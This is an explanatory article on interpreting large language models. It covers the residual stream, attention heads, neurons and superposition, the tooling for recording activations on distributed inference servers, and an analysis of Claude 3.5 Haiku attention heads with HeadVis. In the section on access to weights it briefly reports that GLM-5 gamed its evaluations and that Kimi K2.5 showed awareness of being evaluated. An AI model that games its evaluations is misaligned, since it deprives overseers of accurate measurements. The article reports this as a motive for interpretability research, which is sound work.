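# Interpreting very large language models: attention, neurons and redundant capacity

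## What is inside a large language model, and what it means to interpret it

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes, for every token in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. Tokens are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. To write an answer, the model runs once per token, adding each new token to the text before the next run. The numbers inside the model are either parameters or activations. Training sets the parameters, also called weights, which then stay fixed. Activations are the numbers the model computes from those weights while it processes a particular text, so they differ from text to text.

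Anyone who has a model's weights can record every activation behind an answer. For a page of text, that record is billions of unlabelled numbers, which explain very little by themselves. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers stand for and which of them led to the answer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this task to reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program.

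Interpreting a model can help engineers find the cause of a failure. A model that names the wrong capital for a country may never have learned the right one, or it may have retrieved the right one only for another part of the prompt to outweigh it. The wrong answer looks the same in both cases, but the repair is different. Interpretation may also improve safety. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) hope to expose reasoning steps that a model does not put into words. Finally, if some parts of a model contribute nothing, an engineer could perhaps remove them and make the model cheaper to run. Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) gave this idea some support in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, where they removed about 70% of one large model's attention heads with little loss in average accuracy.

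### The path of one token

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of similar layers. If a transformer is given the unfinished sentence "The parents near the car", the next word should be "are" rather than "is", because the subject, "parents", is plural. For simplicity, we can treat each word as one token. The model predicts the next word at the last position, where the word is the singular "car", so information that the subject is plural has to reach that position from "parents", three positions earlier.

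The model begins by looking up each token in a table, which supplies a list of numbers called an embedding. This list is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. Every layer then adds to it:

$$x_i^{\,l} = x_i^{\,l-1} + (\text{outputs of the attention heads}) + (\text{output of the MLP layer})$$

Here $x_i^{\,l}$ is the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $l$. Each part of the model adds to the stream rather than overwriting it, so a later part can erase an earlier contribution only by adding its negative. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a proposition that the stream is the only channel between layers and between positions. A late layer can therefore use the plural in "parents" only if that information is in the stream, either at "car" or at an earlier position from which a head can fetch it.

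Fetching is the job of attention heads. A head computes, for the current position $i$, a weight for that position and each earlier one, and these weights are its attention pattern. It then adds up information from those positions in proportion to the weights. In the notation that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) use in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified:

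$$a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\; x_j W_V W_O$$

The left-hand formula is the QK circuit. The matrix $W_Q$ turns the stream at the current position into a query, $W_K$ turns the stream at each candidate position into a key, and the dot product measures how well the two match. Dividing by the square root of $d_h$, the number of entries in the query, keeps the scores in a reasonable range. The softmax function then turns them into positive weights that sum to one. The right-hand formula contains the OV circuit, the product $W_V W_O$, which determines what the head copies from a position once the weights are known. A head that helped with verb agreement would need a QK circuit that gives "parents" a high weight when the current word is "car", and an OV circuit that copies the grammatical number.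 Because the two circuits are separate, the attention pattern shows where the information came from but doesn't show what was copied.

An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It cannot reach back to "parents", and can only process what the heads have already brought to "car". It consists of neurons, each of which computes a single number from the stream and adds a fixed list of numbers, its output direction, multiplied by that activation. In older designs the activation is simple: the neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream and replaces any negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU. Most recent models use a gated neuron instead, usually the version called SwiGLU, which *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) traces through the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen model families. For neuron $u$:

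$$n_u = \text{Swish}(x \cdot g_u)\,(x \cdot p_u), \qquad \text{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad \text{MLP output} = \sum_u n_u\, d_u$$

The neuron takes two weighted sums of the stream, one with its gate weights $g_u$ and one with its "up" weights $p_u$. It passes the gate sum through Swish, a smooth curve that stays close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones, then multiplies the result by the up sum. The "down" weights $d_u$ are the output direction. Shazeer (2020) proposed this design in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* and found that it predicted text better than ReLU at the same parameter count, but offered no explanation. The change matters for interpretation because a ReLU neuron's activation is zero or positive, while a gated neuron's can also be strongly negative, so a gated neuron can push the stream in either direction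 along $d_u$.

After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, each score is too. The difference between the scores of "are" and "is" therefore splits into contributions from the original embedding of "car", each head and each MLP layer. This split is exact only if we hold constant the factor by which the model rescales the stream before the unembedding, because that factor depends on the whole stream. The split also covers only direct contributions. A head in layer 10 that carries plural information to the position of "car" may add nothing directly to the score of "are", but neurons in layer 40 may depend on it completely.

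### Mixture of experts and other departures

Many of the largest models replace the single MLP in most layers with a mixture of experts, which is a pool of separate MLP blocks (the experts). For each token, a small component called a router scores the experts and sends the token to a few of them. Only those few run, which keeps the computation per token low. All the experts must still be held in memory, however (*Tying the Loop*, 2026).

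The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a large open model, in July 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for any one token. Each token uses 16 of the model's 896 experts, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Mistral published the weights of another large open model, with one trillion parameters, in October, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

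Kimi K3 also departs from the head formula above. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), 69 of its 93 layers use a form of attention that compresses the earlier text into a state of fixed size, and only 24 keep access to every earlier position. Its layers can also use an attention score to draw on the residual streams of earlier layers, so the plain running sum is only an approximation for this model. The standard anatomy is still the right place to start, and most published findings about heads and neurons concern models that follow it closely.

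### Counting the parts of one model

Bansal and colleagues studied OPT-66B, one of a family of models that Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) at Meta AI described in *OPT*. It has 64 layers, each with 72 attention heads and 36,864 neurons, for a total of 4,608 heads and 2,359,296 neurons. The heads hold 21.7 billion of the model's 66 billion parameters, and the MLP layers hold 43.4 billion.

| Model | Layers | Numbers in the residual stream | Attention heads | Neurons |
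|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 12 | 768 | 144 | 36,864 |
| OPT-6.7B | 32 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 524,288 |
| OPT-66B | 64 | 9,216 | 4,608 | 2,359,296 |

The neuron counts for the two smaller models assume four neurons for every number in the residual stream, which is the usual ratio and the one OPT-66B uses. If so, OPT-125M has exactly as many neurons in total as a single layer of OPT-66B.

The number of parts grows more slowly than the number of parameters. From the smallest to the largest model in the table, the parameters increase about 530-fold, the heads 32-fold and the neurons 64-fold. Much of the difference comes from each part getting larger. A neuron in OPT-125M has 768 input weights and 768 output weights, while one in OPT-66B has 9,216 of each. Larger models also have more neurons for each number in the residual stream. OPT-66B has 256 per number, and all its neurons add to the same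 9,216 numbers, so a single number is unlikely to have a meaning of its own.

### Features, superposition, circuits and ablation

Even if single numbers in the stream mean little, combinations of them may still mean something. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that researchers take to represent one concept. In the textbook example, from word embeddings, subtracting the embedding of "man" from that of "king" and adding that of "woman" gives a result close to "queen", as though one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. This definition of a feature is loose, and in *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions but were not fully confident in any of them.

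Researchers often find neurons that respond to several unrelated things, although the simplest arrangement would give each feature its own neuron. Such neurons are called polysemantic. One might respond to both legal citations and cake recipes, for example. The essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an early count in a small language model, where the neurons examined responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average.

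One proposed explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated it in very small networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 90% of the inputs, the network stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.3 on each of its neighbours. A network can tolerate or filter out this much interference if features rarely occur together. Researchers disagree about whether large language models store their concepts this way.

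Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, and the feature directions lie at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Both neurons respond to both features, but there are only two features, and a rotation would give each its own neuron.

A circuit is a small set of parts, with the connections between them, that carries out one behaviour. Arora and colleagues studied verb agreement in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, using pairs of openings such as "The parents", which calls for "are", and "The parent", which calls for "is". They looked for the neurons that most influenced the choice of verb, counting a neuron separately at each token position. About 200 were enough to keep the model's preference for the correct verb almost intact when all the others were held at their average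 values. Holding only those 200 at their averages almost eliminated the preference.

Holding a part at its average is a form of ablation, which means switching a part off to see what changes. Bansal and colleagues used a simpler form and set the part's output to zero. But the part may seldom produce zero, and the rest of the network may then malfunction for reasons unrelated to the behaviour under study. Suppose the score of "are" in the car sentence is 3 points higher than that of "is", and ablating one head cuts the difference to 0.5. The head evidently matters for this sentence. If the difference stays at 3, the head may be irrelevant, or another part may be compensating for it.

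### Three meanings of "harder with scale"

People who say that larger models are harder to interpret may mean that the work takes more computation and storage, that there are more parts to explain, or that each part is harder to understand. In the last case, a researcher who examines one neuron or attention head in a large model would understand it less well than its counterpart in a small one.

The amount of computation and the number of parts often rise together, which makes them easy to confuse. To measure a head's importance directly, a researcher ablates it and runs the whole set of test questions again. Bansal and colleagues did this for the 64 MLP layers of OPT-66B but judged it infeasible for the 4,608 heads, so they used an estimate that takes less computation. With more computing power they could have tested every head directly, but there would still have been just as many heads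 to understand. The difference is clearer in mixture-of-experts models, where the computation for each token stays modest while the number of experts grows into the hundreds.

Memory and running time measure the computing resources needed, and a model's dimensions give the number of parts, as in the table above, but neither shows how easy each part is to understand. Each neuron could be easy to understand in a model with two million of them, or baffling in a model with a few hundred.

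It is not obvious whether individual neurons should become easier or harder to interpret as models grow. One of the definitions that Elhage, Hume and colleagues considered treats a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. If that is right, more concepts should have their own neuron in larger models, which would make individual neurons easier to interpret. But the number of concepts a model learns may grow as fast as its number of neurons, so many neurons could still represent several concepts at once. Settling the question requires applying the same method and the same measure of legibility to models of several sizes.

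## Recording attention and neuron activity in a model spread over many machines

Comparing models of several sizes starts with recording their activations. On a small model, this takes one line of code. *Migrating to TransformerLens 3* uses GPT-2 as its example, which is small enough to run on a laptop. Calling `run_with_cache` returns the model's predictions for a short text along with its activations, and the researcher can then look up the residual stream or a layer's attention patterns by name. The TransformerLens library records these activations with hooks, which are small functions that run each time one part of the model produces an output. Here, each hook saves a copy of that output.

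With a very large model, the copies of attention and neuron activity can fill a GPU's memory within a single prompt. The software that makes such a model fast enough to use also interferes with the hooks that record this activity.

### How much there is to store

OPT-66B is a convenient example because Zhang and colleagues published its dimensions, including its maximum prompt length of 2,048 tokens. At 16 bits, each number takes two bytes. The residual stream after one layer has 9,216 numbers per token, while each attention head has one weight for every pair of positions:

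$$\text{one layer's residual stream: } 2{,}048 \times 9{,}216 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 38 \text{ MB}$$

$$\text{all attention patterns: } 2{,}048^2 \times 4{,}608 \text{ heads} \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 39 \text{ GB}$$

The last column of the table imagines a model of the same shape that accepts much longer prompts, as most recent models do.

| What is saved | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
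|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, one layer | 19 MB | 38 MB | 1.8 GB |
| Residual stream, all 64 layers | 1.2 GB | 2.4 GB | 118 GB |
| All neuron activations | 4.8 GB | 9.7 GB | 472 GB |
| All attention patterns | 9.7 GB | 39 GB | 92 TB |

Doubling the prompt length doubles the values in the first three rows but quadruples the last, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the prompt length. In OPT-66B, a layer's attention patterns take up more space than its residual stream once the prompt is longer than 128 tokens. A head cannot attend to later positions, so nearly half the entries in each pattern are zero. Leaving them out would reduce 39 GB to about 19 GB, but the size would still grow quadratically.

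Someone investigating a single answer may need far less data. The attention weights from the last position, across all 4,608 heads, take up only 19 MB. But this recording would miss any head whose important activity occurs earlier in the text.

Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, calculate the size of activations other than attention patterns by multiplying the number of tokens, the width of the residual stream, the number of layers and the number of places recorded in each layer. With 1,500 tokens, a width of 8,192 and 80 layers, recording one place per layer produces 1.97 GB of data at 16 bits. Recording the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream produces 5.9 GB.

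That much data is manageable if the program collects it efficiently. Desai and colleagues tested an older tool, which ran the model again for every layer it examined, and it managed 0.6 tokens a second on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Their own system recorded all the layers in a single run and left the analysis until the end, which raised the speed to between 20 and 25 tokens a second. They also applied it to a 70-billion-parameter model, but the speed they give is less certain because the caption of the table reporting it still contains a note to replace dummy values.

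### What splitting and speeding up do to the activations

At 16 bits per weight, OPT-66B takes 132 GB, but an H100, a GPU common in data centres, has only 80 GB of memory, so engineers divide the model among several GPUs. They can give each GPU a different group of layers (pipeline parallelism) or split every layer across the GPUs (tensor parallelism). With tensor parallelism over eight GPUs, each GPU would hold nine of the 72 heads and an eighth of the neurons in every layer. Each GPU computes what its own heads or neurons add to the residual stream, and the GPUs then sum their results so that they all hold the complete stream.

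A hook placed before the sum saves only one GPU's share, while hooks placed after it save identical copies on all eight GPUs. One GPU's copy is therefore enough to record the residual stream, but to record every head or neuron, a researcher has to collect the pieces from all the GPUs. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes DMI-Lib, a system that runs a separate recorder on each GPU. Each recorder labels its data with its GPU's position in the split, and the researcher joins the pieces afterwards.

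Large models usually run on an inference server, a program designed to keep the GPUs busy while it handles many requests. vLLM and SGLang are two widely used open examples. The server joins the tokens of whatever requests are present into one long row, without waiting to assemble a batch of texts, a technique called continuous batching. It also cuts long prompts into chunks that it processes in separate runs. A hook would therefore save a block of activations in which the end of one person's prompt sits beside the middle of someone else's. Matching each activation to its word requires a record of how the server arranged the tokens.

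The server may also record a fixed sequence of GPU operations in advance and replay it for each new token. These recordings, called CUDA graphs, avoid the delay of issuing every instruction separately. An ordinary hook is written in Python and runs on the CPU, so it cannot run inside the replay. Using one means giving up the graphs and often pausing the GPU while the data moves out. Yu and colleagues measured the overhead on models of 4 to 14 billion parameters with seven hooks in every layer. It averaged 47% with ordinary PyTorch hooks and 3.6% with DMI-Lib, which builds the copying into the GPU's own operations.

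Attention patterns are also hard to record, because fast attention code such as FlashAttention never stores them in full. It computes the attention weights in small blocks, uses each block to add up information from other positions, and then discards the weights, since the model needs only the sums. A hook therefore has no complete pattern to copy. To display patterns from a small Qwen model, Yu and colleagues had to switch to slower code that writes them out in full.

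A head's queries and keys are enough to reconstruct its attention pattern, so the pattern itself doesn't need to be stored. In *vLLM Hook v1* (2026), Ko, Fang and colleagues save the queries and keys of chosen heads and recompute the attention weights later. For OPT-66B at 2,048 tokens, the queries and keys of every head would take 4.8 GB, an eighth of the space the patterns need, and their size grows only in proportion to the prompt's length. One of their examples, a detector for malicious instructions hidden in a prompt, uses 41 heads of an eight-billion-parameter model and saves only the last token's query.

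Even an efficient recorder has to move its data from the GPU to the computer's main memory over a connection of limited speed. When Yu and colleagues enabled all 325 hooks in one model, including those for attention patterns, processing prompts took roughly seven to eight times as long as normal. With a small set of hooks, it took 13% to 32% longer. Larger buffers on the GPU only postponed the slowdown. The remaining choices are to wait for the data or record less of it, for instance by skipping some requests.

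Recording can also alter the result slightly. A hook on the queries or keys forces the GPU to write out a value it would otherwise pass directly to the next operation, and the value may lose precision as a result. In a test on a small Qwen model running at 16 bits, Yu and colleagues found that these hooks changed the output, while hooks on the residual stream and the MLP layers left it bit-for-bit identical. Anyone studying an answer that scored only slightly above the alternatives should check that the recorded run still produces it.

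### Goodfire's recording of a trillion-parameter model

In February 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire published *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, an unusually detailed account of recording at this scale. The model was Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters from Moonshot AI, which also developed Kimi K3. Goodfire needed the residual stream of one layer for 3 billion tokens to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into learned features. Researchers call this kind of bulk recording activation harvesting.

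Goodfire's engineers modified SGLang. They first narrowed the problem by preparing all the texts beforehand, so the model only had to read them. A model can read many tokens of an existing text at once, but has to write new text one token at a time. Reading is therefore much faster and gains little from CUDA graphs, so the engineers did without them. A researcher can study a single puzzling answer the same way, by saving the prompt and the answer as one text and running the model over it once with the recorder on.

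They divided the model over eight GPUs and recorded the residual stream just after the MLP layer's output was added to it. By then the GPUs have already combined their partial results, so there is nothing to reassemble. But the stream holds only the sum of the heads' and neurons' contributions, so nobody can recover an individual neuron's activation from it.

The activations then leave the GPU in stages:

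1. The GPU copies them into a staging area in its own memory, which the program has reserved in advance. This is quick, and the model can carry on with the next layer.
2. The program adds a short note to a queue in main memory. The note gives the location of the copy, the texts its tokens came from, and a signal that shows when the copy is complete.
3. A separate thread, meaning a part of the program that runs alongside the rest, waits for that signal and moves the data into a region of main memory suited to fast transfers from the GPU.
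4. Another thread sorts the data, compresses it and writes it to disk.

The sorting undoes the server's rearrangements. The writer uses the lengths in the notes to cut each long row back into separate texts. If a text arrived in chunks, it adds the chunk's starting point to the token's index within the chunk. With chunks of 4,096 tokens, for example, the token at index 100 in the third chunk has index 8,292 in the whole document. The writer stores this position with an identifier for the text, so a researcher can trace any activation to the word that produced it. A mistake here would be hard to notice, because the numbers would look normal even though they belonged to the wrong words.

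Goodfire reports 14,000 tokens a second on one eight-GPU machine, and about six hours for the whole job on ten machines. The figures agree:

$$\frac{3{,}000{,}000{,}000 \text{ tokens}}{14{,}000 \text{ tokens per second} \times 10} \approx 21{,}400 \text{ seconds} \approx 5.95 \text{ hours}$$

A single machine would need about two and a half days. A slower method running at 100 tokens a second would take 347 days, slightly less than Goodfire's figure of "over a year". Goodfire also estimates that a simpler approach on the same hardware would take close to a week, which implies about 500 tokens a second per machine.

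The compressed data came to about 33 TB, or 11 kilobytes per token, and every further layer would add a similar amount. Older projects on much smaller models stored more. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* describes 100 TB of data from a single-layer model, consisting of 100 billion activations of a kilobyte each. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* reported using about 110 petabytes of storage for its interpretability tools for the Gemma 3 models, over 3,000 times Goodfire's total, although the largest of those models has 27 billion parameters. The number of tokens and layers recorded can evidently affect storage more than the size of the model does.

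Training a sparse autoencoder also requires shuffling the activations, so that the autoencoder doesn't learn patterns from the order of the texts. In Anthropic's first method, every machine read the entire dataset, which eventually took days. In the replacement, each machine reads a portion, shuffles it and distributes it among many smaller files, and the process repeats until each group of files fits in one machine's memory. In Anthropic's examples, two passes are enough for 10 TB and three for a petabyte, so a dataset like Goodfire's would need three.

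### Choosing the software

TransformerLens is still the natural choice for close work on a small or medium-sized model, because it gives access to individual heads and neurons and can return attention patterns directly. Larson (2026) announced in *TransformerLens 3.0* that the library supported 48 model designs and about 9,000 models, but that April release could not yet spread a model over several GPUs. Later TransformerLens documentation, *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*, includes an option to do so.

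NNsight suits researchers who don't have the hardware to run a very large model. They write an experiment as ordinary PyTorch code, and the library turns it into a description that another computer can run. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues paired the library with the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared service that keeps large models loaded. The service runs the experiment and sends back only the values the researchers asked to save, so they don't have to download the weights or the full set of activations. Researchers can register for a free key, according to NDIF. The largest model on its home page, *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, is Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters.

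For the largest open models, or for millions of tokens, researchers generally need a modified inference server. *vLLM-Lens*, an extension of vLLM from the UK AI Security Institute, has run on the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2.5. Its developers used four machines, divided the layers into four groups and split each layer over four GPUs. Testing three lie detectors on 371 dialogues took under four and a half minutes. On a smaller model, OPT-30B, vLLM-Lens recorded one layer about 45 times as fast as TransformerLens. The developers ran these comparisons on the same cluster they had used to tune their software, and note that a forthcoming version of NNsight was equally fast on one GPU. As released, vLLM-Lens covers only the residual stream, which is its main limitation.

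The interpretability website Neuronpedia released the interp-engine software in August 2026 to try to combine speed with wider access. It also builds on vLLM, but it can read or change activations at 34 standard points across different model designs. Lin (2026) reports in *Introducing: interp-engine* that it has more than 40 times the throughput of the standard Hugging Face library on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Lin also compared its outputs with those of other tools on more than 50 models and found errors in some of the other tools, so it is worth checking an important recording with a second program.

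| Tool | What it gives access to | Largest model its developers name |
|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Residual stream, heads, neurons and attention patterns | No limit stated; depends on available GPUs |
| NNsight with NDIF | Inputs and outputs of any part of a hosted model | Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters |
| DMI-Lib | Any stored activation; patterns only with slower attention code | Qwen3, 14 billion |
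| vLLM-Lens | Residual stream | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion |
| interp-engine | 34 standard points | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |

The table lists model sizes that developers have tried or offer, and these tools may well run larger models. Kimi K3 is nearly three times the size of the largest model in the table, and most of its layers have no ordinary attention patterns to save.

People who only want to look at an existing analysis can use a web browser. Neuronpedia's *Llama3.3-70B-IT* page lets them select any of the 5,120 attention heads in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and view it in a tool called HeadVis. Neuronpedia added the model in late 2025, and its *Fall Update* called it the largest model the site had supported.

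### Who has access to the weights

All of these tools require the model's weights. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private and give customers access through a service that returns text. Zhang and colleagues cited this obstacle as a reason for releasing the OPT models in 2022. Anthropic's staff could record Claude 3 Sonnet's internal activity and extract tens of millions of features from it, but an outside researcher with the same software and enough GPUs could not have repeated the work without the weights.

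Outsiders therefore study open models, the best of which are some months behind the strongest closed ones. Often they study much weaker models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared the models used in interpretability research with those available at the time and found that most of the models studied lagged far behind even the leading open ones. They attribute this to the cost and technical difficulty of running large models, which shared services and faster servers can reduce.

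Some behaviours may appear only in larger models. The developers of vLLM-Lens cite work from 2026 in which GLM-5, with about 750 billion parameters, gamed its evaluations, and Kimi K2.5 showed awareness of being evaluated. The same researchers did not find these behaviours in smaller models. Explaining such behaviours requires recording a model that shows them, and if that model is closed, only the company that owns it can make the recording.

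## Inspecting attention heads

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present an interactive tool for studying attention heads, which Anthropic released in May. They apply it to four heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's closed models. They could explain one of the four almost completely, and another only in part.

Attention heads are harder to display than neurons. A researcher can rank texts by a neuron's activation and read the top ones, but a head has no single number per token to rank by, and it may copy different information for each pair of tokens.

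### From a metric to a hypothesis

A large model has too many heads to inspect at random, so researchers start with a metric. HeadVis plots every head as a point on axes they choose, and the heads at the extremes often do something recognisable. One metric finds induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If "Aunt Sally" appears in a text and "Aunt" appears again later, an induction head attends from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" and raises the score of "Sally" as the next word. The induction score is the average attention weight a head places on token pairs of this kind in ordinary text. The published code, Anthropic's *headvis*, also computes how much each head attends to the previous token and how widely it spreads its attention.

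In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) used the induction score to pick one of the 192 heads in a small Qwen model. In a passage that repeats the species name *Glenea anticepunctata*, the head attends from each piece of the name to the piece that followed it last time.

Next, the researcher reads passages from a large and varied collection of text, with the head's attention pattern drawn over the words. The code sorts these passages into ten bands by the strength of the head's response, so the researcher sees weak responses as well as strong ones. To test a guess from this reading, the researcher can write a custom sentence, change one word and check whether the attention weights change as predicted. Finally, the researcher breaks the QK and OV circuits into features to find out what the head matched and what it copied.

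### Breaking an attention score into pairs of features

An attention pattern can show that a head attended from "Aunt" to "Sally", but not why it chose "Sally" over the other words. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed QK attribution to answer this. The method needs a dictionary of features, usually from a sparse autoencoder, which approximates the residual stream at each position as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its strength there. The query and the key then become sums too, and the researcher can multiply out their product, just as $(a+b)(c+d)$ becomes four separate terms. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes out the result, which in the notation used here is:

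$$s_{ij} = \sum_m \sum_n \alpha_m\,\beta_n\,\frac{(v_m W_Q)\cdot(v_n W_K)}{\sqrt{d_h}} \;+\; \text{(bias and error terms)}$$

Here $i$ is the position that attends and $j$ is the position it attends to. Feature $m$ has direction $v_m$ and strength $\alpha_m$ at position $i$, and feature $n$ has direction $v_n$ and strength $\beta_n$ at position $j$. Each term belongs to one pair of features. The researcher sorts the terms by size and reads the largest. The error terms cover what the dictionary does not capture.

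Suppose the aunt's name is "Mary Sue" and the text breaks off after a later "Aunt Mary". To use invented numbers, say a "Mary" feature has strength 2 at the last position and a "token after Mary" feature has strength 3 at "Sue". If the head's weights give this pair a weight of 0.5, it adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. A feature for the name of an aunt or uncle, with strength 1 at the last "Mary" and 2 at "Sue", might also pair with itself at a weight of 0.8, adding 1 × 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. Kamath and colleagues found that both pairs, along with several others, contributed to the score in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and that the cross terms contributed little.

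OV attribution does the same for the content the head copies. It multiplies a feature's strength at the attended token by the attention weight and by how well the OV circuit turns that feature into another at the current token.

Kamath and colleagues tested their explanation of the "Aunt Sally" prompt by removing the aunt-or-uncle features from "Sally", but only where the QK circuits of the relevant heads read them. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names. They had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of the heads, probably because other heads started attending to "Sally" when the targeted ones stopped. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many.

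QK attribution explains an attention score, but the softmax turns that score into a weight that also depends on the scores of all other positions. A score of 3 becomes a weight of 95% if the only other position scores 0, but 27% if it scores 4. The head might therefore attend to "Sally" mainly because something lowered the other positions' scores. Attributions for those positions contain that information, but a researcher has to look through them by hand. Many models also rotate the queries and keys according to their position in the text, and this effect on the score does not come from the features.

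### Four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The head that Luger and colleagues explained most fully performs a loose form of induction. In one poem, it attended from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not occurred before. QK attribution paired a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. OV attribution paired a feature for "the current token is a line break" with one that promotes a line break as the next token. The head therefore copies as a literal induction head would, but its matching is fuzzy. Other heads of this type match words across languages, opposites, or the first items of two lists. These heads tend to be in the middle layers, and the induction score tracks them poorly because it counts only identical tokens.

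Another of the four heads, in an early layer, came from a study of how the model tracks line width. It attends from each line break to the previous one, which helps to measure the line in between. On a wider range of text, it was also found to connect the pieces of long words that the tokenizer splits, attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", and the two parts of a year, such as 1776, which the tokenizer splits into "1" and "776".

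A head that handles three kinds of token pair could still be doing one job if its queries and keys did not distinguish them. To check, Luger and colleagues took the pairs for which the head's output was largest and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. The three jobs formed separate clusters in the queries, keys and outputs. This agreed with the patterns, though the researchers treat PCA as a source of hypotheses because it can miss distinctions that lie in other directions.

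For the job involving years, the attributions paired a feature for "1" with a feature for the three digits that followed, which suggested that the head would respond to every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tried different years in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a cut-off that neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had indicated.

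The answer-selection head also got its name from a narrow task. When asked whether the Second World War ended in 1776, 1945 or 1865, Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses 1945. Kamath and colleagues traced this choice to heads that attend to a "correct answer" feature on the right option. These heads work similarly to the multiple-choice heads that other researchers found in DeepMind's Chinchilla. When Kamath and colleagues weakened the feature on the right option and added it to a wrong one, the model's answer shifted.

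However, none of the texts to which this head responds most strongly is a multiple-choice question. Luger and colleagues found it active in sentiment classification and in dialogues between two speakers. PCA gave one continuous cloud with no clusters. In each example, the QK circuit matched a feature marking some content as relevant with a feature for being about to produce such content, and the OV circuit copied content from the attended token. The features differed from example to example.

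To find out whether these were one job or many, the researchers passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and looked for other features that ended up close to it. The nearest ones marked relevant content in other settings. They were almost at right angles to one another in the residual stream, but the key weights brought them together. When the researchers ran the same test on the line-width head's year features, they found only more features about years. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer-selection head has a single, very general job, but they have examined only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test on the rest.

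The last head attends between places, people and teams, in a pattern that at first made little sense. In a custom sentence, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than Modrić, even though Modrić played for Real Madrid. The researchers then generated 185 sentences, each stating that five cities are in the same country when one is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four. If nationality had no effect, this would happen in about 20% of sentences.

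The QK circuit shows the cause. Cosine similarity is 1 for two lists of numbers that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. After subtracting the averages, Luger and colleagues found a mean similarity of −0.47 between a country's query and the keys of its own cities, and +0.01 for cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have a similarity of +0.17, so the head's weights reverse the sign. They call this same-set suppression. These measurements are solid evidence for what the head does in such sentences, but many of the ordinary texts the head responds to do not fit the description, and some are not about places.

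### When a readable pattern misleads

One of those texts was about a trip to Zambia. The same-set head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in the phrase "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. QK attribution showed that the most important feature on "a" was about Zambia, which the words alone don't reveal. An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, and had written Zambian features into the residual stream at "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the weight to 0.08. The median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27, so the head does suppress attention when the country matches, but some of the original weight was specific to Ivory Coast.

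A token's position can thus hold information that has little to do with the token itself. Literal induction also depends on this. "Sally" can match a later "Aunt" only because an earlier head has written at "Sally" that the previous word was "Aunt". Luger and colleagues traced the Zambian feature by ranking all the heads by their attention from "a" to "chikumbuso". Their open release does not include this ranking function.

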